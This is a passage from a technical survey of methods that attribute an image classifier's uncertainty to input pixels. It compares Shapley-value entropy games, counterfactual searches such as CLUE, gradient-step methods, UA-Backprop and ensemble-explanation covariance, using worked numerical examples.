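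The search could also find a reference that makes the classifier certain only because of tiny changes that a person would barely notice. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that such a reference would introduce artefacts into the map. Limiting the search to images the decoder can produce reduces this risk, but the search still directly targets high confidence. Geiger and colleagues' diffusion model avoids this circularity by creating healthy images without using the classifier. It did about as well as their autoencoder, whose search does use the classifier, so the circularity doesn't appear to explain the gains on medical images. However, an image generator that doesn't use the classifier can't guarantee the near-zero entropy that Perez and colleagues' method needs.

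Finally, the reference always belongs to the predicted class. If the classifier leans towards 4 for a digit that the writer meant as a 9, the map shows where the digit differs from a clear 4. Removing those differences would make the classifier more certain of the wrong answer. When the correct class is unknown, a user could compute a second map with a reference from the runner-up class and compare the two maps, but this would require another search and another path.

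## Dividing entropy with Shapley values

A path integral changes all the pixels gradually and adds up the effects on the entropy. Another approach treats each pixel as either known or hidden and measures how the entropy changes when a hidden pixel becomes known. The change depends on which other pixels are already known. For example, the top of a digit's loop may settle the class if the rest of the digit is visible but reveal almost nothing if it's hidden. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in game theory, where a group earns money together and each member's contribution depends on who else has already joined. He averaged each member's contribution over every order in which the members could join.

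### The formula and its axioms

Suppose there are d features, and v(S) is a number that describes what happens when only the features in the set S are known. In game theory, v is a game and the features are its players. The Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of j to S. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before j in a random order. With three features, the empty set has a weight of 1/3, each of the two single features 1/6, and the pair 1/3.

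This formula is the only one that satisfies all four of the following axioms. Efficiency, also called completeness, means that the contributions sum to v(all features) − v(no features). Symmetry requires equal values for two features that contribute equally to every set. The third axiom requires a value of zero for a feature that contributes nothing to any set. Linearity means that the values for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the values for each game.

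However, the axioms apply only after someone has chosen v. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several choices that researchers have used to explain the same predictions. The results differ so much that Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness theorem meaningless as an argument for any one choice. The same problem arises with entropy.

### Two games for entropy

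Watson and colleagues define two entropy games in the method now known as InfoSHAP. Let Y be the label, x the input and x_S its known features. In what we can call the partial-information game, the value of S is the entropy that remains when only those features are known:

v(S) = H(Y | x_S)

In the full-information game, we fill in the hidden features in every way consistent with the known ones, calculate the entropy for each completed input, and take the average:

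v*(S) = E[H(Y | X) | x_S]

Both games have the value H(Y | x), the entropy of the prediction, when every feature is known, but they start from different values when no feature is known. The partial-information game starts from H(Y), the entropy of the label before any input is seen, so its Shapley values sum to H(Y | x) − H(Y). The full-information game starts from H(Y | X), the average entropy of the prediction over all inputs, so its Shapley values sum to H(Y | x) − H(Y | X).

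For any set S, the gap between the games is

v(S) − v*(S) = E[D(p(Y | X) ‖ p(Y | x_S)) | x_S]

This is the average divergence of the fully informed predictions from the partly informed one. It is never negative, and it is zero when the hidden features add no information about the label. The algebra is the same as for an ensemble in which each way of filling in the hidden features is a member. The total uncertainty corresponds to v(S), the average entropy of the members to v*(S), and their disagreement to the gap. Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's value in the partial-information game is its value in the full-information game plus its value for the gap.

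Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, split variance instead of entropy in the same way. Their programs play tic-tac-toe and Minesweeper, and the features are squares of the board. One part of the uncertainty about the result comes from hiding squares, and the other would remain even if the program saw the whole board, for example because the opponent moves at random.

Learning a feature's value can raise the entropy as well as lower it. In an example from Watson and colleagues, a feature equals 1 with probability 0.8. The label is positive with probability 0.75 when the feature is 1, and evenly split when it is 0. The label's entropy is 0.61 nats before we see the feature, and it rises to 0.69 if we see a 0. The feature's attribution is then 0.08 nats in the partial-information game. In the full-information game it is 0.10 nats, because we subtract the average entropy once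 we know the feature, which is 0.59, from 0.69.

### The exclusive-or example

Suppose the input is two independent fair bits, and the label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. When neither input bit is known, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing one leaves the entropy unchanged, since the label still depends on the other, but knowing both reduces it to 0. In the partial-information game, the first bit added therefore contributes 0 and the second contributes −1. Each bit comes second in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is −½ bit.

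In the full-information game, every completed input determines the label, so the average entropy is zero whichever bits are known. Both bits therefore get a Shapley value of zero, and the map is blank even though the two bits completely determine the label.

The full-information game does better under a different rule. Suppose the first bit is a switch and the second is a message. If the switch is on, the label equals the message. If it is off, the label is decided by a fair coin toss. The table shows the results of both games under both rules, in bits, for an input with the switch off.

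| Known | Exclusive-or, partial | Exclusive-or, full | Switch off, partial | Switch off, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither bit | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| First bit | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second bit | 1.00 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Both bits | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Shapley value, first bit** | −0.50 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| **Shapley value, second bit** | −0.50 | 0 | −0.09 | 0 |

The label is random because the switch is off, so the full-information game assigns the switch the whole ½ bit by which this input's entropy exceeds the average. In the partial-information game, the values of the switch and the message are small and cancel, because the message makes the label look more predictable until we learn that the switch is off.

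The partial-information game measures how much information each feature provides about the label. It suits someone gathering information piece by piece, such as a doctor choosing tests. The full-information game assumes that the classifier always has the complete input, and measures how each feature makes the prediction more or less uncertain than it is for a typical input. This is closer to what a user wants to know when a classifier is uncertain about a photograph, and Watson and colleagues use this game in all their experiments.

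### What a zero contribution means

Watson and colleagues prove that, in the partial-information game, a feature's contribution to a set S is zero for every possible input if and only if the label is conditionally independent of the feature given the features in S.

A zero for a single input is weaker evidence. In an example adapted from Watson and colleagues, X and Z are fair bits, and the label is positive with probability 0.3 + 0.4X − 0.2Z. Learning that X = 1 raises the probability of a positive label from 0.4 to 0.6. The entropy is 0.67 nats at both probabilities, so X contributes nothing even though it changes which class is more likely. Watson and colleagues prove that exact coincidences of this kind have probability zero if we draw the distribution at random, but near-coincidences may be common.

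The theorem doesn't cover the full-information game, and the table shows that its conclusion fails there in both directions. In the exclusive-or example, the label depends on the second bit once we know the first, but the second bit's contribution is zero. In the other example, the switch alone gives no information about the label, which is evenly split whichever value the switch takes, but the switch's contribution to the empty set is ½ bit. The theorem therefore doesn't support the maps in the experiments, which come from the full-information game.

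A Shapley value also averages contributions to many sets, and these can cancel, as they did for the face and the leash in the earlier example.

### Estimating the values

The full-information game needs only a classifier that accepts complete inputs. Watson and colleagues apply the plug-in entropy formula to each completed input, and they can use the aleatoric or epistemic part instead if the classifier is an ensemble. The partial-information game needs the label's probabilities given each set of known features. If we can fill in the hidden features correctly, we can average the classifier's probabilities over the completed inputs and take the entropy of the average. This entropy estimate tends to be too low with few samples. Koenen and colleagues, however, call the required probabilities intractable and give their intractability as a reason for using the full-information game.

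The larger obstacle is the number of sets, which is 2ᵈ for d features, or about 10²³⁶ for a digit image of 784 pixels. Watson and colleagues reduce the work by sampling sets, and they note that the formula gives far more weight to each very small or very large set than to a medium-sized one. For one feature out of 40, there are over 500 billion sets of the other 39 to consider. About 0.1% of these sets account for half the weight, but reaching 90% would still take just over half of them.

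Another option is to draw random orders and reveal the features one at a time. For 784 pixels, each order takes 785 evaluations of v and gives one contribution for every pixel. The contributions in each order add up to the right total, so their averages do too, however few orders we draw. The estimates for individual pixels are less reliable. If a pixel's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, averaging 100 orders leaves a standard error of about 0.005 nats. An entropy of 0.6 nats spread over 784 pixels averages less than 0.001 nats per pixel, so the error could easily be larger than the contribution.

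Grouping pixels into regions helps with both problems. A 4 × 4 grid has 16 regions and 65,536 sets of regions, few enough to evaluate them all. For electricity forecasts, Koenen and colleagues combined 87 inputs into six groups, which left 64 sets.

Grouping inputs also changes the attribution, because a group's Shapley value need not equal the sum of its members' values. Suppose the label depends on whether the number of ones among three fair bits is odd or even. In the partial-information game, the entropy doesn't fall until all three bits are known, so each gets −⅓ bit. If we treat two of them as a group, the group and the remaining bit get −½ each, but the two grouped bits had a total of −⅔ when treated separately.

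For digit images, Watson and colleagues avoided the enumeration by using a version of DeepSHAP, an approximation that works backwards through the network's layers. They trained networks on pairs of similar digits, such as 4 and 9. The upper loop of a 9 lowered the epistemic uncertainty, while the odd angle and small bottom loop of an 8 raised it. These findings are plausible, but they checked them only by eye.

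Sundararajan and Najmi also show that DeepSHAP can break the axioms. For the product of three features that all go from 0 to 1, each feature's exact Shapley value is ⅓. If a network first multiplies two of them and then multiplies the result by the third, DeepSHAP gives the first two ¼ each and the third ½.

### Filling in hidden pixels

For each set of known pixels, the classifier also needs values for the hidden ones. The simplest source is another image. If half of the pixels come from a 4 and the rest from a randomly chosen 7, the collage is unlike anything in the training data. The classifier's entropy on it may be high because the strokes don't join up, or misleadingly low because networks can make very confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Both errors distort the attribution map. Watson and colleagues warn that attributions should be treated with caution when a model has to extrapolate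 like this.

A more realistic method fills in the hidden pixels with values that are likely given the visible ones. But this can give credit to pixels that the classifier ignores. If an ignored pixel usually matches one the classifier uses, revealing the ignored pixel changes the likely values of the other, and therefore the average entropy. Sundararajan and Najmi found this with a model of diabetes progression, where seven of the ten features had no effect on the output but still received nonzero attributions.

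Using only training images that exactly match the visible pixels is worse still. If no other training image matches the image at any pixel, the first pixel revealed leaves only the image itself, so that pixel gets the entire change. Each pixel comes first equally often, so all pixels get the same attribution.

Watson and colleagues compared several ways of filling in hidden values on simulated data with four features, where they could calculate the true Shapley values. No method was always best, but those that modelled the dependence between features tended to do better when the features were correlated. Modelling this dependence probably matters more for images because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, although a result from four features may not hold for the many pixels in a photograph.

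Farhadyar and colleagues instead trained a network on boards with random squares hidden, so that masked inputs were no longer unfamiliar. Their boards had only 9 or 16 squares, so they could calculate exact values for comparison. For the uncertainty that would remain if the whole board were visible, the rank correlation between estimated and exact values was between 0.69 and 0.85, depending on the game and opponent. A separate network trained to imitate the player on masked boards had correlations between 0.49 and 0.64. For the entropy of the hidden squares, which only the main method could explain, the correlation was between 0.56 and 0.76. Estimation can therefore introduce substantial errors even with 16 features.

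### Testing whether a feature matters

An attribution map describes one input, but a developer may want to know whether a feature affects the uncertainty across inputs. Watson and colleagues test whether a feature's attributions concentrate around zero. They use conformal inference, which builds intervals with guaranteed coverage from held-out data.

They split the data in half, fit the model on one half and calculate the feature's Shapley value for every example in the other. For a 90% interval, they sort these values and cut off about 5% at each end. If a new example comes from the same distribution, whatever its shape, its Shapley value is equally likely to take any rank among the held-out values, so it falls inside the interval about 90% of the time. With 1,000 held-out examples, their formula gives the 51st and 951st smallest values, which cover 900 of 1,001 possible ranks, or 89.9%.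 Using the 50th value as the lower end raises the coverage to 90.0% and restores the guarantee of at least 90%.

They checked the method on simulated data in which five of ten features determined the variance of the outcome. Over 50 repetitions, the intervals for models of the outcome's mean and variance covered an average of between 89.5% and 90.4% of new values. For a model of the variance, a typical irrelevant feature had an interval from −0.04 to 0.06. The narrowest interval for a relevant feature ran from about −0.2 to 0.3, and the widest from −0.5 to 1.0.

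All ten intervals contained zero, even those of the features that mattered. This is expected because the attributions measure differences from an average, and a relevant feature will raise the uncertainty of some examples and lower that of others. The useful evidence is the width of the interval, and the user has to decide what counts as narrow. Watson and colleagues describe a narrow interval around zero as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a feature is uninformative.

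They acknowledge that the test is also poorly suited to pixels. Unlike blood pressure, which means the same thing for every patient, a given pixel may be part of a loop in one image and background in the next. Its interval could be narrow just because the important strokes usually fall elsewhere.

### Outputs with several parts

Some models predict several quantities at once, such as the temperature at noon and at one o'clock. Koenen and colleagues extend the full-information game to such outputs, written Y₁, …, Y_T, with three levels of entropy:

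- The marginal level uses H(Yₜ | x), the entropy of each part separately.
- The sequential level uses H(Yₜ | Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁, x), the entropy that each part adds once the earlier parts are known.
- The joint level uses H(Y₁, …, Y_T | x), the entropy of the whole output.

The sequential entropies add up to the joint entropy by the chain rule of entropy, which generalises Shannon's third condition. Shapley values are linear, so a feature's sequential values also add up to its joint value. The sequential values therefore show where in the output a feature affects the joint entropy.

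The marginal values don't generally add up to the joint value, because the marginal level ignores dependence between the parts. Suppose a model predicts two coin tosses, a feature determines whether the second toss is independent of the first or a copy of it, and both settings are equally common. Each toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats in either case, so the feature's marginal values are zero. But the joint entropy is 1.39 nats when the tosses are independent and 0.69 when the second is a copy, and the average is 1.04. For a copy, the feature's joint value is therefore −0.35 nats, and at the sequential level all of it belongs to the second toss.

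Koenen and colleagues define a cross-component value as the sum of the marginal values minus the joint value. In the coin example it is +0.35 nats, meaning that the feature raises the dependence between the tosses 0.35 nats above the average. They tested the method on simulated data in which one of four features affected only the correlation between outputs. That feature received no attribution at the marginal level but the largest negative attribution at the sequential level. In a model of bicycle rentals, the morning temperature on one weekend day reduced the uncertainty of the forecast for the whole day and made different times of day more dependent on one another.

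*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that any method satisfying the Shapley axioms for several outputs must treat each output separately. Koenen and colleagues get around this by attributing the joint entropy. It is a single number that already includes the dependence between outputs, so the ordinary Shapley value applies to it.

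Joint entropy is hard to estimate when a model provides only samples. For one forecasting model, two standard estimators gave substantially different shares for the cross-component values. This does not affect a classifier that gives an image a single label, because the three levels are identical when there is only one output.

### Shapley values and path integrals compared

If hidden pixels take their values from a single reference image x⁰, then v(S) is the entropy of an image that takes the pixels in S from x and the rest from x⁰. The Shapley values then sum to H(x) − H(x⁰), as do integrated gradients computed along a path from x⁰ to x.

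With two pixels, a pixel's Shapley value is the average of its contributions along two paths, one changing pixel 1 first and the other changing pixel 2 first. In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) picture these paths as the edges of a rectangle and the straight path used by integrated gradients as its diagonal. They show that the two methods agree if the output is a sum of functions of single features or contains simple products of features, but entropy has neither form.

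The earlier two-pixel classifier has a logit gap of x₁ − x₂. Moving from the reference (5, 1) to the image (2, 2) reduces this gap from 4 to 0. The change in pixel 1 accounts for 3 of that drop and the change in pixel 2 for 1.

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 first | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.603 |
| Pixel 2 first | 0.502 | 0.101 | 0.603 |
| Shapley value | 0.497 | 0.106 | 0.603 |
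| Straight path | 0.452 | 0.151 | 0.603 |

The straight path divides the entropy 3 to 1, in proportion to each pixel's effect on the gap. The Shapley value gives pixel 2 a smaller share because pixel 2 changes either first, when the gap goes from 4 to 3, or last, when it goes from 1 to 0. The entropy changes fastest when the gap is between 3 and 1, and all of that change is credited to pixel 1.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that Shapley values approach integrated gradients if we divide each pixel's change into many small steps and treat every step as a separate player, because most random orders then stay close to the diagonal. They also prove that each method is the only one to satisfy its own list of axioms, but this does not determine which division a user should prefer. The Shapley list includes a condition on outputs that never fall as a feature rises. This condition rarely applies to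 entropy, because a pixel that moves a classifier from one class to another first raises the entropy and then lowers it. The list for integrated gradients includes proportionality, which produces the 3-to-1 split.

The intermediate images also differ. A straight path blends the image with its reference, while the Shapley value uses collages of the two. Sundararajan and Najmi think the collages are likely to be less realistic. However, Watson and colleagues' method doesn't need gradients, so it also works for decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps.

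In practice, the choice of reference may matter more than the choice between the two methods. Perez and colleagues compare an image with one counterfactual, whereas Watson and colleagues compare it with the average over many inputs. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that if hidden features take their values from randomly chosen reference inputs, regardless of the visible features, the Shapley values equal the average of those computed for each reference. Suppose an image has an entropy of 0.69 nats, its counterfactual has 0.08, and the average over the reference inputs is 0.30. The contributions then sum to 0.61 nats against the counterfactual and 0.39 against the average, whichever method divides them. A user could combine Shapley values with a counterfactual reference. If that reference differed from the image in only one region, and we treated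 the region as a single player, both methods would attribute the entire change in entropy to it.

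## Attribution by altered images, backward redistribution and model disagreement

A counterfactual image can serve as a reference for path integrals or Shapley values, but it can also be an explanation by itself. If a classifier is unsure about a handwritten digit, a user can compare the digit with a similar one that the classifier is sure about. Other methods leave the image unchanged and either pass the uncertainty backwards through the network or compare the explanations of an ensemble's members.

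### Searching for a more certain image

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, look for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the classifier certain. Their method, CLUE (counterfactual latent uncertainty explanations), came before the path method of Perez and colleagues and uses the same kind of autoencoder, whose decoder G turns a short code u into an image. For an image x, it searches for the code that minimises

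H(G(u)) + λₓ Σᵢ |Gᵢ(u) − xᵢ| + λ_y d(p(G(u)), p(x))

The first term is the predictive entropy for the altered image, though any differentiable measure of uncertainty can be used. The second is the total change in the pixels, and the third is the difference between the classifier's predictions for the original and altered images.

The constant λₓ sets how heavily the objective penalizes changes to the image. For digits, Antorán and colleagues set it to 25 divided by the number of pixels, 784, which is about 0.032. A total change of ten units in their rescaled pixel values therefore adds 0.32 to the objective, so the change lowers the objective only if it reduces the entropy by more than 0.32.

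The search starts from the encoder's code for x and takes at most 35 steps. At each step, the program decodes the current code, calculates the objective and follows its gradient back through the classifier and the decoder to adjust the code. Starting from a code of zeros worked equally well on small tables of data, but on digits it led to larger changes for a similar fall in uncertainty.

Perez and colleagues' search raises the probability of the class the classifier already predicts. CLUE only lowers the entropy, which can be equally low for any class, so an uncertain 4 can turn into a clear 9. The constant λ_y discourages such switches. Antorán and colleagues set it to zero in their main experiments. They also found that with a value of around 0.7, the classifier labelled the altered digits correctly more often than the originals. Larger values generally removed less of the uncertainty.

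### Reading the difference map

If Δᵢ is the change in pixel i, CLUE's map shows |Δᵢ| · Δᵢ, the square of the change with its original sign. Squaring makes small changes, which may be only reconstruction noise, less visible. A change of 0.8 is eight times as large as one of 0.1 but appears 64 times as strong on the map.

A positive value means that adding ink there would make the classifier more certain, and a negative value means that removing ink would. The map can therefore mark the gap in an open loop, which a method with a black reference can't do. The user also doesn't have to choose a class to explain, which is difficult when several are about equally likely.

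The values are changes in brightness, though, and don't divide the entropy among the pixels. Suppose the decoder can close a loop only by thickening the whole stroke, and thickness doesn't affect the classifier's output. The thickened pixels will still appear on the map, but Perez and colleagues' path integral would give them zero, because changing them doesn't affect the entropy at any point on the path.

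CLUE also depends on the decoder being able to reproduce whatever makes the image unusual. When Antorán and colleagues used small autoencoders, encoding and decoding an uncertain digit removed much of its entropy before any search. Suppose the entropy is 0.9 nats for the original, 0.4 for its reconstruction and 0.1 for the final image. The search accounts for only 0.3 nats of the 0.8-nat drop. The other 0.5 nats were lost in reconstruction, and the map will show the autoencoder's reconstruction errors as if they were sources of uncertainty.

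Larger autoencoders preserved more of the original entropy and led to smaller changes. Antorán and colleagues point out that developers can train an autoencoder on unlabelled images, so a shortage of labels need not limit its quality. Wang and colleagues, however, found that CLUE tended to mark several stretches of an object's boundary, and they argue that it can fail on complex images because the generator has difficulty producing a less uncertain version.

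### Several explanations for one input

There is often more than one way to change an input so that the classifier becomes certain about it. Antorán and colleagues give an example from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The classifier was uncertain about a woman over 45 with one prior conviction and a felony charge. Changing the charge to a misdemeanour and removing the conviction made the classifier certain, but so did changing her sex to male and her age to between 25 and 45. A user shown only one of these changes would get an incomplete account of the uncertainty.

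To find alternatives, Antorán and colleagues add random noise to the starting code and repeat the search. With digits, the results often belonged to different classes but still resembled the original. In a few cases, the search did not lower the uncertainty significantly, which they blame on a poor starting point.

*δ-CLUE* (2021) uses this to produce sets of explanations. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) reports that different starting points lead to different solutions, but that many of these are redundant. Its own variant, ∇-CLUE, measures the diversity of a set and optimises for it directly.

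Another variant from the same paper, GLAM-CLUE (global amortised CLUE), avoids running a separate search for every input. It is "amortised" because it does most of its computation once and reuses the result, and "global" because it describes how the model behaves over many inputs. It is meant as a summary for people auditing a model, so it serves a different purpose from a map of one photograph.

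A set of explanations can't always be combined into one map. Suppose a digit has a half-closed loop. Turning it into a 9 adds 0.5 to the pixels in the gap, and turning it into a 4 subtracts 0.5 from them. The average change is zero, so the averaged map is blank where the digit is ambiguous, and the user has to see both altered images.

### Stepping down the entropy gradient

Oriented, modified integrated gradients (OMIG) alters the image without an autoencoder. It changes the pixels themselves in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the entropy fastest:

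x⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ˡ⁾ − ε · ∇H(x⁽ˡ⁾) / ‖∇H(x⁽ˡ⁾)‖

Here ∇H is the gradient of the entropy, ‖∇H‖ is its length (rescaled for the number of pixels), and ε is the step size. The map is the image after a fixed number of steps minus the original image. The program repeats this for many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and averages the maps. Like CLUE's, the contributions are changes in pixel values. Despite the method's name, they don't add up to the change in entropy as they do with integrated gradients.

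Dividing by the length of the gradient prevents the steps from becoming tiny near an even split. The earlier two-pixel classifier has a logit gap of x₁ − x₂, so for the image (2.1, 2) the gap is 0.1 and the entropy is 0.69 nats. Six steps, each 0.5 times the plain gradient, raise the gap only to about 0.38. Six normalised steps of length 0.5 raise it to 4.34 and lower the entropy to 0.07 nats. The map then shows +2.12 for pixel 1 and −2.12 for pixel 2.

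At an even split, such as (2, 2), the gradient is zero and cannot be normalised. Adding noise moves about half the copies towards one class and half towards the other, so the average is again close to zero. For the image (2.1, 2), noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each pixel puts about 76% of the copies on one side of the split and 24% on the other, and the values in the averaged map are ±1.10 instead of ±2.12. Averaging therefore weakens the map most for images near an even split.

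With more than two classes, the steps may also reduce the less important part of the uncertainty first. Lowering the entropy raises the logit of every class whose surprise is below average. For the probabilities (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), these are the two leading classes. If the pixels can change each logit independently, the steps push down the third class and leave the other two tied, with an entropy of 0.69 nats and no gradient to separate them. The noise can break the tie, but may do so differently in different copies.

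### Meaningful features or adversarial changes

A person may not notice the changes that lower the entropy fastest. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy explained how tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a network's output. Suppose a two-class network's logit gap is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and the gap is zero for some grey image. If we change each pixel by 0.05 in the direction of its weight, the gap moves by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.10 nats, although each pixel has changed by only 5% of the range from black to white.

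Antorán and colleagues found that one step down the entropy gradient turned an image of a real digit into a noisy-looking image with low entropy, which they call an adversarial example for uncertainty. The step also changed pixels that are black in every digit. When they averaged the size of the gradient over the test set, the result looked like white noise.

They also compared this single step with CLUE and with a method they call U-FIDO, which hides some pixels and fills them in with values predicted from the rest. U-FIDO chooses which pixels to hide so that the entropy falls while few pixels change. The table shows the average results for uncertain digits. An altered image that is far from every training image is more likely to be unrealistic.

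| Method | Fall in entropy | Distance to nearest training image |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 0.60 | 6.90 |
| U-FIDO | 0.41 | 4.89 |
| CLUE | 0.63 | 4.37 |

The gradient step lowered the entropy almost as much as CLUE did but ended much further from the training images. The distance measure may favour CLUE, because autoencoders tend to produce smooth images, while scattered noise adds to the distance at every pixel. On credit-card data with 23 features, the gradient step lowered the entropy more than CLUE did and ended closer to the training data. The evidence against plain gradient steps is therefore stronger for images than for small tables.

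In another test, Antorán and colleagues trained classifiers on artificial data from a generator that also supplied the true label probabilities. This let them check whether a change to an image lowered the real ambiguity or only the classifier's entropy. On digits, CLUE did best and the gradient step did worst, judged by both the fall in ambiguity and the size of the change.

Unlike the gradient step in these tests, OMIG takes many steps and averages over noisy copies. Averaging removes patterns that vary from copy to copy, which should make the map less noisy, but it can't remove a pattern that all the copies share. In the 784-pixel example, the gradient has the same direction for every copy on the same side of the even split, so the averaged map still consists of tiny changes everywhere. A smooth map that outlines an object is more plausible than noise, but it could still include changes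 that matter only to the network.

Lowering the entropy by changing the image along the map doesn't settle the question either, because adversarial changes also lower it. A more informative check would be to run the changed image through a separately trained classifier. If that classifier's entropy also fell, the changes would be less likely to exploit a quirk of one network, although two networks can share a weakness.

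An adversarial map can still be an accurate explanation if the network does respond to the faint pattern that the map shows across the whole image. CLUE might miss this pattern because its decoder can't draw it. A developer looking for flaws in the network may want the unrestricted map, while a user deciding whether to retake a photograph needs to see changes that could occur in a real photograph.

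### Passing the entropy back through the classes

Wang and colleagues designed UA-Backprop to work without a generator or a search. They required the contributions to add up to the whole uncertainty, to be positive, and not to vanish when the gradient is small. The method divides the uncertainty among the classes, then among the logits and finally among the pixels.

The first step gives each class its own term in the entropy formula. For total uncertainty, the term for class k is −p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ, where p̄ₖ is the class's average probability over the ensemble. For aleatoric uncertainty, it is the average of −pₖ log pₖ over the members, and for epistemic uncertainty, it is the total term minus the aleatoric term. This difference is never negative, because −p log p is concave, and it is approximately the score Cₖ used earlier for retinal photographs.

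In the second step, each class passes its share to the logits, since a class's probability depends on all of them. The softmax derivative of pⱼ with respect to zᵢ, divided by pⱼ, is [i = j] − pᵢ, where [i = j] is 1 if i and j are the same class and 0 otherwise. UA-Backprop turns these numbers into positive coefficients with another softmax:

cⱼ→ᵢ = exp(([i = j] − pᵢ)/τ₁) / Σₖ exp(([k = j] − pₖ)/τ₁)

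The coefficient cⱼ→ᵢ is the fraction of class j's share that goes to logit i, and τ₁ is a temperature. The coefficients for each j add up to 1, so none of the uncertainty is lost. Wang and colleagues set τ₁ to 0.08 for handwritten digits and 0.55 for colour images.

The table shows these steps for a single network with class probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, using τ₁ = 0.55. The last column gives the ordinary derivative of the entropy with respect to each logit.

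| Class probability | Class share (nats) | Logit share (nats) | Entropy derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.22 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| **Sum** | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Although the first class is twice as probable, the second gets the largest share because −p log p is greatest at a probability of about 0.37 and falls towards zero on either side. When one class is nearly certain, the other classes get most of the entropy, so the map emphasises the parts of the image that affect their logits.

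The derivative is negative for the top class, but UA-Backprop still assigns that class's logit 0.22 nats. When the classes are equally likely, all the derivatives are zero. With two classes, UA-Backprop would still assign each logit 0.35 nats, so this step doesn't make the map blank.

The third step requires a map of how each pixel affects each logit. Wang and colleagues mostly use FullGrad, an existing method for explaining class scores. FullGrad multiplies each pixel by the gradient of the logit with respect to that pixel and takes the absolute value. It then adds similar terms for the network's biases, the constants added inside each layer. Another softmax, with temperature τ₂, makes each map positive and scales it to sum to 1. UA-Backprop multiplies each map by its logit's share of the uncertainty, adds the results and averages the sums over the ensemble's members.

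The scaling guarantees completeness, since each logit's whole share reaches the pixels. But any map that sums to 1, even a random one, would also give completeness, whereas completeness in a path integral follows from how the entropy changes along the path.

The softmax over pixels also gives a positive share to pixels that have no effect. Suppose FullGrad gives the pixels of a three-pixel image raw values of 0, 0.01 and 0.05 for some logit. With τ₂ = 0.02, the value that Wang and colleagues use for colour images, their shares are 7%, 11% and 82%. With τ₂ = 0.3, which they use for digits, the shares are 31%, 32% and 37%, so the pixel with no effect gets almost as much as the most important one. This conflicts with their claim that the method gives zero to a pixel that doesn't affect the uncertainty.

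The formula takes absolute values separately for each logit, so it needs one gradient per class for each ensemble member, although Wang and colleagues describe the calculation as a single backward pass. Five networks with ten classes each would need 50 gradients, still far fewer than the 1,000 in the earlier path-integral example. The method also doesn't require training an autoencoder or finding a counterfactual.

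The method can also show a conflict between two regions that cancels out in other maps. In the earlier example, the animal's face is evidence for "cat" and its leash is evidence for "dog". If the face affects only the cat logit and the leash only the dog logit, then at an even split the method assigns 0.35 nats to each logit and redistributes it to the corresponding region. Both regions therefore appear on the map, whereas their Shapley values measured from an empty picture were zero.

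### Explaining disagreement between members

Layer-wise relevance propagation explains a network's output by passing it back one layer at a time, with each unit dividing its share among the units that fed into it. Wang and colleagues write that the method has no direct extension to uncertainty, partly because the entropy and softmax functions violate its requirements. Bley and colleagues avoid this problem by explaining each ensemble member's ordinary output and then measuring how much the explanations differ.

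What they explain is the variance of the members' outputs, not the entropy of their average prediction. If member m outputs yₘ and the average output is ȳ, the variance is

s² = (1/M) Σₘ (yₘ − ȳ)²

Expanding the square turns the variance into a weighted sum of products yₘyₘ′, one for each pair of members. If eₘ is the explanation of member m's output, with one number per pixel, Bley and colleagues attribute the product yₘyₘ′ to pairs of pixels. Pixels i and j receive eₘ(i) · eₘ′(j). Adding up these products with the weights from the variance gives

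Rᵢⱼ = Covₘ(eₘ(i), eₘ(j))

Rᵢⱼ is the covariance between the contributions of pixels i and j across the members. The diagonal entry Rᵢᵢ is the variance of pixel i's contribution.

If each explanation adds up to the member's output, the entries of R add up to the variance s², because the variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its terms. If every member's explanation assigns zero to a pixel, all the entries for that pixel are zero. The method works with any way of explaining individual outputs, including layer-wise relevance propagation and the gradient multiplied by the input, but errors in those explanations carry over to R.

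Suppose an ensemble has two members, the image has two pixels, and the members' explanations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both members output 1, so the variance of the output is zero, even though the first member relies entirely on pixel 1 and the second on pixel 2. Each pixel's contribution is 1 for one member and 0 for the other, so both diagonal entries of the explanations' covariance matrix are 0.25. The off-diagonal entries are −0.25 each, so the four entries sum to zero.

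The table compares this with three other pairs of explanations. The last column splits the off-diagonal entries equally between the two pixels, which is the same as summing each row of the matrix.

| Explanations | Outputs | Variance | Diagonal | Off-diagonal | Row sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | −0.25 | 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) and (0, 0) | 2 and 0 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |
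| (1, 0) and (0, 0) | 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.25, 0 | 0 | 0.25, 0 |
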